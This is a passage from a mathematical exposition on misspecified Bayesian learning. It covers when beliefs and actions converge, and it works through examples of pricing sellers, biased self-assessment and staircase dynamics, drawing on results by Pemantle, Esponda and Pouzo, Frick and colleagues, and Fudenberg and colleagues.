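The noise no longer has to act in every direction, as long as it moves the process off the stable set. A small example shows why this is the right requirement. Suppose two variables u₁ and u₂ receive the same shock with strengths b₁ and b₂. Their average is stable, but their difference d is unstable:

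d_{n+1} = (1 + λ/n) d_n + (b₁ − b₂) ξ_{n+1}/n.

If the strengths are equal and d starts at zero, d stays at zero. The average also tends to zero, so both variables converge to the unstable point with probability one. If the strengths differ even slightly, d grows like (b₁ − b₂)W n^λ, and convergence has probability zero. Both cases occur in the environmental game to which Murooka and Yamamoto apply the theorem. Which one occurs depends on whether the players have exactly the same view of the environment.

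Another reason their general model needs the weaker condition is that the shock acts directly on only four of its eight state variables, the average beliefs. The other four, which measure how informative past signals have been, have no noise of their own.

The condition on b fails if two or more independent directions are perpendicular to H, because at least one combination of them is then also perpendicular to b. The theorem therefore covers a single common shock only if there is exactly one such direction. This is enough for their model, which has one positive eigenvalue and seven negative ones, but not for problems with several unstable directions.

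Pemantle's proof relies on bounded noise, but normal shocks are unbounded, so Murooka and Yamamoto change the steps that use the bound. To show that the process leaves the stable set, they consider only shocks between −1 and 1, which move it enough. To show that it may never return, they need the later shocks to have a finite total variance. A normal shock has finite variance, so dividing it by t gives a variance of at most a constant times 1/t², and the sum of these variances converges.

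The drift error is harmless because its effect shrinks faster than that of the noise. With steps of size 1/t, an error of K/t moves the process by at most K/t² in one period and by about K/t over all periods after t. Over the same periods, the noise moves it by an amount of order 1/√t, which is a hundred times as large as 1/t when t is 10,000. Bayesian players' drift errors are this small in many models because the variance of their beliefs falls like 1/t and, away from the edges of the set of models, their actions differ from what they would be under certainty by at most a constant times 1/t.

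The artificial policy in the previous section does not meet this condition. That learner reverses its choice near the even split, so when its average θ is just above 1/2, the drift is about −1/4 instead of +1/4. The error remains 1/2 in later periods, and the learner can converge to the even split even though the outcomes remain random.

Benaïm and Mathieu Faure had already allowed normally distributed shocks in 2012. But Murooka and Yamamoto point out that the 2012 theorem concerns cooperative processes, in which a rise in one variable never slows the growth of another, and that its conditions on the noise exclude perfect correlation.

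### Too little noise

When a learner never randomises, its belief determines its next action and therefore the next change in its action frequency. The frequency is random only because the belief is, so it does not meet the noise condition of Pemantle's theorem. One has to apply the theorem instead to the data that determine the belief, such as the share of 1s in the two-action example.

The noise can also disappear at the equilibrium. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this happens at pure strategies when players choose at random and the randomness fades. They also point out that one such learning rule reaches an unstable point with positive probability.

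Even constant noise may fail to keep play away from an equilibrium that attracts on one side. In an urn model where a share x of the balls is red, each new ball is red with probability f(x) and white otherwise. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) studies a point p where f(p) = p and f(x) is above x on both sides. The share then tends to rise towards p from below and to rise away from p from above. Whether the share can converge to p depends on whether the ratio (f(x) − x)/(p − x) tends to more or less than 1/2 as x approaches p from below.

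The linear calculation explains this threshold. If the ratio tends to a number ρ, the drift alone shrinks the distance to p like n^(−ρ), while the later shocks can move the share by about n^(−1/2). If ρ is below 1/2, the distance shrinks more slowly than the effect of the shocks, so the share can approach p from below without ever crossing it. If ρ is above 1/2, the shocks eventually push the share past p, and it then has a chance of moving away from p permanently.

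The earlier example in which x2 always yields 3/4 has the same structure with the sides exchanged. When the share of 1s is above 3/4, the learner chooses x1 and the share tends to fall towards 3/4. When the share is below 3/4, the learner chooses x2 and the share falls further. On the attracting side, the drift is 3/4 − x, so ρ = 1. This is above the threshold, which agrees with the earlier finding that play converges to x1 with probability zero.

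### Choice rules that jump

Pemantle's theorem and its extensions require the drift to be approximately linear near p. Murooka and Yamamoto's players choose from a continuous range of actions, and their best choices vary smoothly with their beliefs. But a learner with finitely many actions and no payoff shocks switches abruptly between actions where it is indifferent, which is where mixed equilibria usually lie. The drift has no matrix of derivatives at such a point, so the theorems do not apply.

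This is not a serious obstacle in one dimension, because the proof above used only the direction of the drift and not its slope. *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) requires a drift f with f(x)(x − p) ≥ 0 near p and a lower bound on the variance of the noise. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2006) also states the one-dimensional result in terms of the sign of the drift. Under payoffs B, the share of 1s has a drift of 3/4 − x above 1/2 and 1/4 − x below it, and the outcomes have a variance of 3/16, so both the sign condition and the variance bound hold.

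With more dimensions, the learner's payoffs can sometimes take the place of linearisation. Consider a learner that believes its actions do not affect outcomes and always takes the action that would have earned the most on the past data. Let M_t be that highest total after t periods, and G_t the total the learner has really earned. When the learner takes its next action, the new outcome adds the same amount to that action's total on the data as to the learner's earnings. M therefore rises by at least as much as G, and since both start at zero,

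M_t ≥ G_t in every period.

Under payoffs B with a uniform prior, the learner does choose this way and earns an average of 3/4 per period. In the long run, some action must therefore average at least 3/4 on the data. At the even split, the data contain equal shares of 1s and 0s and both actions average only 1/2, so the frequency cannot converge there.

The same inequality applies to the three-action cycle, whose centre the faulty theorem was supposed to exclude. With the payoffs given earlier, every action's true average payoff is zero, but at the centre its average on past data is −1/3. Suppose the learner has a uniform prior and the three outcomes have independent normal noise of equal variance. Near the centre, the learner's expected payoffs then differ from the averages on past data by an amount that shrinks exponentially, too little to affect the comparison. The frequency therefore converges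 to the centre with probability zero. Its only other possible behaviour is to approach the attracting triangle, so the learner follows the cycle with probability one.

In both examples, the learner would earn more at the equilibrium than it expects to, which the inequality rules out in the long run. This argument does not apply to the artificial policy because, near the even split, that policy takes the action that did worse on past data. The inequality also does not rule out the even split under payoffs A, where the learner expects 1/2 per period and earns 1/4.

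## Which models can a learner come to believe in the long run?

The three-action learner of the earlier sections never settles on a belief, because its closest model cycles around a triangle. Such a loop is impossible when the models lie on a line. Esponda and colleagues consider a learner whose models are single numbers between 0 and 1, with exactly one closest model at each action frequency. If the process has finitely many equilibrium models, the learner's belief converges to one of them with probability one, however many actions are available.

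### From many actions to a line

Requiring a unique closest model excludes cases like Berk's coin, where 1/4 and 3/4 fit a fair coin equally well. Esponda and Pouzo note that, for a coin, the divergence falls as θ rises towards the true probability and increases beyond it. At most two models can therefore tie, one on each side of the truth, and adding all the models between them removes the tie. With several actions, uniqueness has to hold for every mixture of actions, not just for each action, because a weighted sum of two curves with one minimum each can have two minima.

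If the closest model is unique, it changes continuously with the frequency. It also moves in only one direction along any mixture of two frequencies. To see this, mix σ and σ̃ in proportions a and 1 − a. The overall misfit is a weighted average of the misfits of the single actions, so

K(θ, aσ + (1 − a)σ̃) = a K(θ, σ) + (1 − a) K(θ, σ̃).

If the same model is closest at both σ and σ̃, it minimises both terms on the right, so it is closest at every mixture of the two. Likewise, a model that is closest at two mixtures is closest at all mixtures between them. The closest model therefore cannot go up and later come down as the mixture weight a rises from 0 to 1, because it would then pass through some value twice, with other values in between.

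The closest model of a mixture therefore lies between the closest models of its parts. Esponda and colleagues also require positive curvature, ∂²K/∂θ² > 0, at any closest model strictly between 0 and 1. The closest model then keeps moving as the mixture changes, instead of staying at an interior value.

The closest model need not move in proportion to the action frequencies. Suppose Nyarko's monopolist is sure that α = 40 and considers every β from 3 to 3.8. It comes to believe β = 3 if it always charges the low price and β = 3.8 if it always charges the high price. By the earlier formula, β = (3 + 92σ)/(1 + 24σ), the closest model is already halfway between these values, at 3.4, when the firm charges the high price in only one period out of 26.

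Let θ_x denote the closest model when the learner always takes action x, and let F(θ) denote the set of actions it may take when it is certain of θ. On the slow clock, the action frequency always moves towards a mixture of the actions in F(θ), where θ is the current closest model. The closest model rises if θ_x is above θ for all of these actions, and falls if θ_x is below θ for all of them. In the remaining cases, some mixture of these actions has θ as its closest model. That mixture is an equilibrium, so θ is an equilibrium model.

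If a learner has fifty actions, its action frequency has 49 dimensions, but a picture of the interval shows the direction in which the closest model moves. Only the speed of that movement depends on the full frequency.

### Why the belief converges

If there are finitely many equilibrium models, they divide the interval into pieces, and within each piece the closest model either always rises or always falls. If the direction changed inside a piece, upper hemicontinuity would make both actions that raise the closest model and actions that lower it available at the point of change, so that point would be another equilibrium model.

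If a solution starts in a piece where the closest model rises, it comes within any chosen distance of the upper end. A single time limit works for all starting points, even those just above the lower end. The learner has finitely many actions, so the closest models for the actions it takes there are all at least some fixed distance above the lower end. The solution therefore doesn't slow to a standstill, unlike the point on the circle in the section on attraction. Once a solution has passed the upper end, it cannot come back below it.

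θ(σ_t) converges. If it instead oscillated forever between two values, it would cross some stretch inside a single piece in both directions infinitely often. But once tracking is accurate, a frequency in the middle of a rising piece follows a solution that goes to the upper end and stays near or above it, and the chaining argument keeps the frequency from coming back down. The same reasoning applies to falling pieces. The limit cannot lie inside a piece, because solutions leave every such point, and the ends 0 and 1 are possible limits only if they are equilibrium models.

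The learner's belief then concentrates on this limit, because models any fixed distance from it eventually fit worse by a fixed amount. The argument requires only solutions that start near the actual frequency, so the correction to the tracking theorem does not affect it.

The action frequency may still fail to converge. If x1 has a duplicate under payoffs A, the belief converges to 1/2, but nothing determines how x1 and its duplicate divide their half of the periods. With a uniform prior, the number of outcomes the learner has seen can be worked out from its belief, so a policy can depend on the date. If, whenever it wants either action, the learner uses x1 from period 1 to 2, the duplicate from 2 to 4, x1 from 4 to 8 and so on, the share of x1 oscillates forever between about 1/3 and 1/6.

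### Attracting and repelling models

A model θ* is attracting if there is an ε > 0 such that

- θ_x ≥ θ* for every θ in (θ* − ε, θ*) and every x in F(θ), and
- θ_x ≤ θ* for every θ in (θ*, θ* + ε) and every x in F(θ).

Whenever the learner is certain of a model slightly below θ*, it takes actions whose data move its belief up to θ* or beyond. Whenever it is certain of a model slightly above θ*, the data from its actions move its belief down. If θ* is 0 or 1, only one of these conditions applies.

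A model θ* strictly between 0 and 1 is repelling if no action in F(θ*) has θ_x = θ* and there is an ε > 0 such that

- θ_x ≤ θ* − ε for every θ in (θ* − ε, θ*) and every x in F(θ), and
- θ_x ≥ θ* + ε for every θ in (θ*, θ* + ε) and every x in F(θ).

The condition on pure actions is included because pure equilibria are never repelling. The endpoints of the interval, 0 and 1, are excluded for the same reason. The closest model of a mixture lies between the closest models of its actions, so a mixture has 0 as its closest model only if one of its actions does. Therefore, if 0 is an equilibrium model, some pure action supports it, and the same is true of 1.

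These definitions match the ones for action frequencies. Let A be the set of equilibria whose closest model is θ*. Esponda and colleagues prove that θ* is attracting exactly when A is an attracting set, and that A is then also robustly attracting, so some full-support prior leads to θ* with positive probability. They also prove that an interior θ* is repelling exactly when A is nonempty and every equilibrium in it is mixed and repelling. They further claim that the learner never comes to believe a repelling model, but this claim depends on the proof with the gap described in an earlier section.

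Some equilibrium models are neither attracting nor repelling. In the earlier example where x2 always yields 3/4, the model 3/4 attracts only from above.

With finitely many equilibrium models, at least one must be attracting. If the closest model moves down in the lowest piece of the interval, 0 is attracting, and if it moves up in the highest piece, 1 is attracting. Otherwise it moves up in the lowest piece and down in the highest, so at some equilibrium model in between it switches from moving up below that model to moving down above it, which makes that model attracting.

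### An example with two thresholds

Esponda and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an example that has two actions, x0 and x1. The outcome is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 after x0 and 1 after x1. The learner believes that the mean is some θ between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the action, so the closest model is θ(σ) = σ(x1), the share of x1. A learner that is certain of θ takes x1 if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 and x0 if θ is outside that range. At 1/3 and 2/3 it may take either.

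They specify this policy without payoffs, but simple payoffs produce it. Let x0 have payoff 0 and x1 have payoff 37/36 − (y − 1/2)², which is higher the closer the outcome y is to 1/2. A learner certain of θ expects a payoff of 1/36 − (θ − 1/2)² from x1, which is positive exactly when θ is within 1/6 of 1/2.

| Current closest model | Action | Closest model moves |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/3 | x0 | down, towards 0 |
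| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | x1 | up, towards 1 |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | x0 | down, towards 0 |

Of the three equilibrium models, 0 and 2/3 are attracting and 1/3 is repelling. At 0 the learner always takes x0, and its model is exactly right about the outcomes of x0. The closest model reaches 2/3 within ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of slow time if the share of x1 starts just above 1/3, and it comes down to 2/3 in ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 units if the learner starts out always taking x1.

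As the learner grows more certain of a mean of 2/3, its action keeps changing, because small movements of its belief around 2/3 change which action it prefers. It continues to take x1 in two thirds of all periods. With the payoffs above, it expects zero from both actions, but the average payoff of x1 is actually −2/9. The learner therefore loses about 0.15 per period and would do better by always taking x0.

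The payoffs also imply that convergence to the model 1/3 has probability zero. A belief with mean m and variance v gives x1 an expected payoff of 1/36 − (m − 1/2)² − v. After t periods v is about 1/t, so the learner switches actions when m is about 1/3 + 3/t. This switching point moves by only about 3/t² per period. On either side of it, the average outcome drifts away from it at a rate of at least about 1/(3t). The outcomes also have constant variance, so the one-dimensional noise argument from the previous section applies.

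Which attracting model the learner reaches depends on its prior. Under a uniform prior, m is 1/2 but v is 1/12, so the learner starts with x0. It would need at least about 35 observations, with an average near 1/2, to prefer x1. The average of 35 outcomes of x0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.17, so this learner will most likely end up at 0.

### Following the belief directly

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, do without the action frequency. The current belief determines the action, and the action determines the distribution of the next outcome, so the belief on its own is a Markov process, whose future depends only on its present value. In their main analysis there are finitely many models. They classify certainty of a model θ as follows:

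- It is locally stable if the belief converges to it with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided that the initial belief is close enough to it.
- It is globally stable if the belief converges to it with probability one from every full-support prior.
- It is unstable if it has a neighbourhood that the belief leaves with probability one from every full-support prior inside it.

Instability in this sense rules out convergence to θ. A belief that converged to θ would eventually stay in the neighbourhood, but from any date it leaves with probability one. Because the definition refers to the actual random process, the argument does not depend on carrying a result over from a differential inclusion to the learner.

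Frick and colleagues establish these properties by adapting a standard argument about correctly specified learners. Suppose θ is the true model and R is the odds on a false model θ′ against θ. An outcome y multiplies R by q_θ′(y)/q_θ(y). This factor averages 1 because y occurs with probability q_θ(y). The odds are therefore a martingale, meaning that their expected next value equals their current value. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that is never negative converges with probability one. His theorem also covers nonnegative supermartingales, whose expected next value is at most their current value.

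The first step fails under misspecification. Take the fair coin and the models 0.6 and 0.3 from the first section. Each 1 multiplies the odds on 0.3 against 0.6 by 1/2, and each 0 multiplies them by 7/4. The average factor is 1.125, so the expected odds on the worse model, 0.3, grow. Starting from even odds, the expected odds after a hundred flips are about 130,000 to 1, because rare histories with many 0s dominate the average. A hundred flips with fifty 1s leave the odds at 1 to 794.

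Taking a root shrinks the contribution of these histories. The fourth root of the odds is multiplied by (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.841 after a 1 and by (7/4)^(1/4) ≈ 1.150 after a 0. These factors average 0.996, so the fourth root is a supermartingale. The square root is not, because its factors average 1.015.

Some power always works if one model is strictly closer than the other. For a power r, the average factor is

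M(r) = Σ_y q(y) [ q_θ′(y) / q_θ(y) ]^r,

where q(y) is the true probability. M(0) is 1, and the slope of M at zero is the divergence of θ minus the divergence of θ′. If θ is closer, the slope is negative, so M(r) is below 1 for small enough r.

The probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches c times its initial value is at most 1/c. If the odds on 0.3 start at 1 to 10,000, their fourth root starts at 1/10 and must grow tenfold for the odds to become even, so the probability that they ever do is at most 1/10.

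When outcomes depend on the belief, so does M(r). Frick and colleagues show that θ is locally stable if a single power r gives M(r) < 1 against every other model at all beliefs near certainty of θ, except perhaps at certainty itself. The bound then implies that a belief that starts close enough to certainty probably never leaves the neighbourhood. If it stays, the odds converge, and their limit must be zero because further outcomes would keep moving them at any other value. If instead some other model satisfies the same inequality against θ at all beliefs near certainty of θ, the same reasoning shows that the belief must leave the neighbourhood, so θ is unstable.

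The expected change in the logarithm of the odds depends directly on the divergences, but the logarithm has no lower bound, so neither Doob's theorem nor the probability bound applies to it. Frick and colleagues construct an example where θ has a smaller divergence than every rival at all nearby beliefs but is still unstable.

### A continuous range of actions

The supermartingale method also works when the learner has infinitely many actions. In an example of Frick and colleagues, a firm's average sales are 𝑐 − 𝑏 × price. The firm is learning the intercept c but is wrong about the slope b. Suppose that c is really 12 and b is 1, but the firm believes that b is 2 and that c is between 0 and 40. If its average estimate of c is θ, it maximises revenue by charging θ/4. At that price, its closest model is

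12 + (2 − 1) × θ/4 = 12 + θ/4.

Whatever the firm believes initially, it charges between 0 and 10, so its closest model has an intercept between 12 and 22. Intercepts outside that range always fit worse than the nearer endpoint, so their weight in the firm's beliefs goes to zero. The firm then charges between 3 and 5.5, which puts the closest model's intercept between 15 and 17.5. Repeating the argument narrows the range to between 15.75 and 16.375. The ranges shrink to 16, which is globally stable. The firm ends up charging 4 and earning 32 per period, although a price of 6 would earn 36.

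### When learning slows down near certainty

M(r) has an advantage over the divergence when a learner collects less information as it becomes more certain. Frick and colleagues consider a person who learns about their own ability θ by paying for feedback. The learner chooses a precision g, and the feedback is positive with probability θg plus a base rate that does not depend on ability.

Suppose the true ability is 0.2, the only alternative is 0.8, and the true base rate is 0.30. The learner thinks the base rate is 0.29, so gives ability slightly too much credit for good news.

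| Precision | True chance of good news | Model 0.2 | Model 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| 0.01 | 0.302 | 0.292 | 0.298 |

At high precision the true ability fits much better. At low precision the false one does, because overestimating ability makes up for underestimating the base rate. Writing b for the error in the base rate and p for the chance of good news, the divergence of 0.2 minus that of 0.8 is approximately

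[ b² − (b − 0.6g)² ] / [2p(1 − p)] = (1.2bg − 0.36g²) / [2p(1 − p)].

As g shrinks, the term favouring the truth falls with the square of g, while the term favouring the false model falls only in proportion to g. The false model therefore wins once g is below 10b/3 (1/30 here), however small b is.

The learner does reduce its precision this far. Suppose it wants to guess its ability with a small squared error, and precision g carries a penalty of 0.1g³. If it assigns probability m to 0.8, the value of the feedback is roughly proportional to m²(1 − m)²g², and the best precision is about 4m²(1 − m)². This is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only 0.0004 at m = 0.01. It is below 1/30 when m is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9.

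Between those values, the evidence on average favours the true ability. Below 10 per cent it favours 0.8, so a learner who is nearly convinced of the truth starts to doubt it. The belief tends to hover around 10 per cent until a run of good news pushes it above 90 per cent, where the evidence again favours 0.8.

When the learner is nearly certain of either ability, g is so small that both models underestimate the chance of good news, though 0.8 does so by less. If 0.8 gave the exact chance, the odds on 0.2 against 0.8 would be a martingale, and the odds raised to any power r between 0 and 1 would be multiplied at each step by a factor that averages below 1. The actual chance of good news is higher than 0.8 predicts, and good news favours 0.8, so the average factor is even lower. The true ability, 0.2, is therefore unstable, and the false one, 0.8, is locally stable.

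Frick and colleagues also prove that if a learner with the correct base rate would learn the truth, then any underestimate of the base rate, however small, makes the highest ability globally stable, whatever the true ability is. Any overestimate makes the lowest ability globally stable. The condition holds, for example, if the cost is proportional to g raised to a power greater than 2. A learner with the correct base rate also learns more slowly near certainty, but the true model still fits best at every positive precision.

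The usual test for equilibrium cannot detect this difference, because a learner who is certain buys no feedback. All models then predict the same base rate and fit equally well, so every ability is an equilibrium model. If the learner also received free feedback in every period, with a precision clearly above 1/30, the true ability would fit better at every belief, and the error of 0.01 would do no lasting harm.

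### What each approach assumes

| | Esponda and colleagues, one-dimensional case | Frick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Finitely many | Finitely or infinitely many |
| Models | An interval, with one closest model at each frequency | Finitely many in the main results |
| Choices near certainty of the limit | May switch between actions | Must lead to outcome probabilities that vary continuously with the belief |
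| Behaviour when the belief does not converge | Outside this case, frequencies can still be tracked | Not described |

Murooka and Yamamoto later extended the differential inclusion to infinitely many actions. Frick and colleagues extended their elimination argument to intervals of models, as in the pricing example. By their simplest test, θ is locally stable if it is the only closest model under the behaviour it induces. This test works with finitely many models and continuous behaviour near certainty, but they note that it can fail with infinitely many models.

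The continuity requirement excludes the model 2/3 in the threshold example, because the learner switches actions at beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty of that model. Replacing the interval with the eleven models 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 meets the requirement, because none of them leaves the learner indifferent, but it changes the result. Both 0.6 and 0.7 are unstable, because a learner nearly certain of 0.6 takes x1, whose outcomes favour higher models, and a learner nearly certain of 0.7 takes x0, whose outcomes favour lower ones.

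The attracting share of x1 is now 0.65, where the models 0.6 and 0.7 fit equally well. Each x1 lowers the log odds of 0.6 against 0.7 by 0.035 on average, and each x0 raises them by 0.065. The learner chooses x1 when its weight on 0.6 is above about 41 per cent and x0 when it is below, so the weight keeps returning to about 41 per cent. With eleven models, the learner's share of x1 therefore converges to 0.65 but its belief never settles, whereas with the full interval of models it becomes certain of 2/3.

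## When does play settle on a single action?

In the threshold example of the previous section, the learner becomes certain of the model 2/3 but still switches between its two actions for ever, so certainty about the model is not enough for play to settle on one action. If play does settle, the frequency of the chosen action tends to 1. Action frequencies can only converge to an equilibrium, so play never settles if there is no pure equilibrium. There is none for the learner with payoffs A or, as Esponda and Pouzo note, for Nyarko's monopolist.

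### When one supporting belief is not enough

An action is a pure equilibrium if at least one belief over the closest models justifies it. Fudenberg and colleagues show with an example that this is not enough for play to settle on the action. A seller posts a price of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and each period a new customer buys if the good is worth at least that much to them. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7. The seller overestimates how much valuations vary and considers two models, one in which they are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and one in which they are spread evenly from 2 to 10.

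| Price | True chance of a sale | Chance under the range 0 to 8 | Chance under the range 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

At a price of 5, the two models are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, so they are equally close to the truth. A seller who is certain of the high range charges 5, and one who is certain of the low range charges 4. A price of 5 is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one. But while the seller charges 5, each sale multiplies the odds on the high range by 5/3, and each failure to sell divides them by the same factor. The log odds follow a random walk without drift, as in Berk's coin example, so a run of poor sales eventually convinces the seller of the low range, and the seller cuts the price. A myopic seller cuts it as soon as its weight on the high range falls below one half.

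Fudenberg and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, called uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium. Each closest model at the action belongs to a group of models that predict the same outcomes for that action. For every such group, some belief over its models must make the action optimal for the current period. The price 5 fails because the low range forms a group of its own. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that every settled action meets the requirement, however patient the learner is.

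Their proof supposes that the learner keeps taking an action that is not uniform because of some closest model p. After t periods, the outcome frequencies typically differ from the true probabilities by about 1/√t. With a probability that does not shrink to zero, the deviation is toward p's predictions. A deviation of this size gives p a log-likelihood advantage of order √t, which is enough to concentrate the belief near p. For example, if the seller makes 45 sales in 100 periods at a price of 5, the odds on the low range grow by a factor of (5/3)^10, or about 165. A zero–one law implies that such deviations recur forever with probability one, so the learner must eventually abandon the action. The argument fails if the prior gives extremely little weight to the models around p, and Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which play then settles on an action that is not uniform.

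An action can settle even though the belief never does. In another of their examples, a learner bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with four white balls, one red and one blue. The learner wrongly believes that no colour makes up more than half of the six balls. Of the compositions it considers possible, two fit best: three white, two red and one blue, or three white, one red and two blue. Its belief swings between these two for ever, but if a correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one nothing, white is the best bet under both.

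### A frequency of 1 without a settled action

The seller's price never settles, but if the seller is myopic, the frequency of the price 5 tends to 1. While the seller charges 5, the log odds on the high range follow a random walk without drift, which is certain to return to zero but takes infinitely long on average. Once the weight on the high range falls below one half, the seller charges 4. The high range predicts sales at that price exactly, so the log odds then rise by 0.131 per period on average and soon bring the seller back to 5. The seller keeps returning to 4, but the share of periods at that price tends to zero because spells at 4 have a finite average length, while spells at 5 have an infinite one.

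The share of periods in which the seller charges 4 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t. The log odds drift upward only in those periods, by an average of 0.131 each time. A driftless walk with steps of ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51 that is pushed back up whenever it falls below zero is on average about 0.41√t above zero after t periods. The seller must therefore have charged 4 about 0.41√t/0.131 ≈ 3.1√t times, which is roughly 310 of the first 10,000 periods (3 per cent) and 3,100 of the first million (0.3 per cent).

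None of this can happen at a strict equilibrium. As the frequency of the equilibrium action approaches 1, the learner's belief concentrates on the closest models, and no other action is optimal for beliefs near those models.

For equilibria that are not uniform, Fudenberg and colleagues give a condition meant to rule out a frequency of 1 for the equilibrium action when the learner is myopic. Suppose that one of the closest models, p, makes the equilibrium action suboptimal. Other actions tie with the equilibrium action at the edge of the beliefs that support it, and the condition requires p to fit the outcomes of each of these actions strictly better than any other model does. Whenever the learner switches to one of them, the new data then reinforce the switch.

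The seller does not meet this condition, because the high range fits better at the replacement price of 4. The seller would meet it if only 55 per cent of customers were willing to pay 4. The low range, which predicts 50 per cent, would then fit better than the high range, which predicts 75 per cent. The log odds on the high range would fall by 0.089 per period at a price of 4, so each cut from 5 to 4 would have a fixed chance of being permanent. The seller would therefore eventually settle on 4.

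The general proof is less secure because it uses a version of the tracking theorem that is false in general, in which the solution starts exactly at the current frequency. The condition also does not cover actions that the learner takes only when it is further from the edge. Suppose there are two models, and once the learner is nearly certain of p, it takes a third action whose outcomes favour the other model. This action sends the learner back, so its absences from the equilibrium action again have a finite average length, while its spells at the equilibrium action have an infinite average length. The frequency of the equilibrium action therefore tends to 1 even though the condition holds. With two models, the conclusion is safe if p fits better under every action that the learner takes on p's side of the edge.

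### Positive reinforcement

These results say where play cannot settle. For a large class of problems, Esponda and colleagues also argue that it must settle somewhere. As in the previous section, the models form an interval, with one closest model at each frequency. The actions have an order, and two things hold:

- Constant play of a higher action leads to a higher closest model.
- A learner that is certain of a higher model takes an action at least as high.

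One of their examples is a buyer who overlooks adverse selection, the tendency of a low price to attract only poor goods. Suppose sellers' own valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each good is worth 0.6 more to the buyer than to its seller. The buyer offers a price of 0.1, 0.2, … or 1.0, and the seller accepts if the offer is at least the seller's own valuation. Goods bought at price a are worth 0.6 + a/2 to the buyer on average, so a higher price brings in better goods. The buyer knows how often sellers accept at each price, but thinks the goods it buys have the same average value θ at every price. It therefore expects to earn a(θ − a) per period by offering a, and chooses the price nearest to θ/2.

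Higher prices raise the buyer's estimate of θ, and a higher estimate raises the price it offers. At a price of 0.4, the goods it buys are worth 0.8 on average, so it offers half of that, which is again 0.4. This is the only equilibrium. The buyer earns 0.16 per period there but would earn 0.18 at a price of 0.6. It doesn't realize this because it expects a higher price to bring in more goods but not better ones.

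Overconfidence can have the same effect. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose average output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is the return to effort. The worker overestimates their ability and blames disappointing output on a low θ. Greater effort makes ability a smaller part of the total, so the estimate of θ rises, which makes effort more attractive.

### The staircase

A graph shows where such a process can end up. The horizontal axis is the model θ of which the learner is certain, and the vertical axis is the closest model given the action the learner takes at θ. Where action x is the only choice, the graph is flat at height θ_x, the closest model when x is always played. Where the learner is indifferent between actions, mixing them produces every height in between, so the graph is vertical. Since higher beliefs lead to higher actions, the graph is a staircase that only goes up.

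The equilibrium models are the points where the staircase meets the diagonal. If a flat part crosses the diagonal, the equilibrium is pure and its model is attracting, because the learner takes x on both sides of θ_x and x moves the belief towards θ_x. If a vertical part crosses the diagonal, the equilibrium is mixed and its model is repelling, because the learner takes an action that lowers its belief when the belief is just below the crossing and one that raises it when the belief is just above. In the only remaining case, the diagonal passes through a corner, where the learner is indifferent at θ_x itself. Esponda and colleagues exclude corners by requiring all pure equilibria to be strict, and conclude that the action settles on a pure equilibrium with probability one.

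The staircase has finitely many steps, so there are finitely many equilibrium models, and the belief converges to one of them. It cannot converge to a repelling one, so the limit is θ_x for some strict equilibrium x. Once the belief is close enough to certainty of θ_x, x is the only choice, so the action itself settles, not just its frequency.

### A case with three attracting and two repelling models

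Suppose a learner chooses among actions 0, 1 and 2, which produce an outcome of 1 with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, and an outcome of 0 otherwise. The learner thinks this probability is some θ that doesn't depend on the action, and starts with a uniform prior over θ. The payoff is 0 for action 0, the outcome minus 0.3 for action 1, and twice the outcome minus 1 for action 2. A myopic learner therefore switches from action 0 to action 1 when its posterior mean of θ rises above 0.3, and from action 1 to action 2 when it rises above 0.7.

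| Average θ | Action | Model that the action leads to | True payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The flat parts of the staircase cross the diagonal at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the vertical parts cross it at 0.3 and 0.7. The learner could stay at 0.3 by playing actions 0 and 1 equally often, and at 0.7 by playing actions 1 and 2 equally often.

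To rule out 0.3, define the surplus after n periods as

(number of 1s + 1) − 0.3(n + 2).

The learner's average θ is above 0.3 exactly when the surplus is positive. The learner then takes action 1 or 2, and the surplus rises by at least 0.2 per period on average. When the surplus is negative, the learner takes action 0, and the surplus falls by 0.2 per period on average. From a surplus of 2, the chance of ever returning to zero is less than 3 per cent. The surplus therefore changes sign only a finite number of times and then moves away from zero in proportion to n, so the average θ cannot tend to 0.3. By symmetry, it cannot tend to 0.7 either, so the learner settles on one of the three actions with probability one.

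Play can easily settle on the wrong action. The learner begins with action 1. If the first two outcomes are both 0, which happens a quarter of the time, its average θ falls to 1/4 and it switches to action 0. It then has at least a 70 per cent chance of taking action 0 for ever. So it has at least a 17 per cent chance of ending up earning nothing, and by symmetry it is just as likely to end up with the best action.

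### For which policies the staircase result is secure

The second step of the general proof relies on the theorem about repelling equilibria, and that theorem's proof has a gap. Like that theorem, the staircase result is false for some upper hemicontinuous policies. For example, payoffs B give positive reinforcement and two strict equilibria, but a learner with the artificial policy constructed earlier will most likely switch between the two actions forever.

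The surplus argument completes the proof for a myopic learner who maximises its payoff, has a smooth prior and thinks that a yes-or-no outcome does not depend on its actions. The result also holds for every upper hemicontinuous policy if no vertical part of the staircase crosses the diagonal, as in the buyer's case, because there is no repelling model to exclude. If the models make different predictions for different actions, each crossing needs a separate argument based on the randomness of the outcomes.

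### Which equilibria play can reach, and from where

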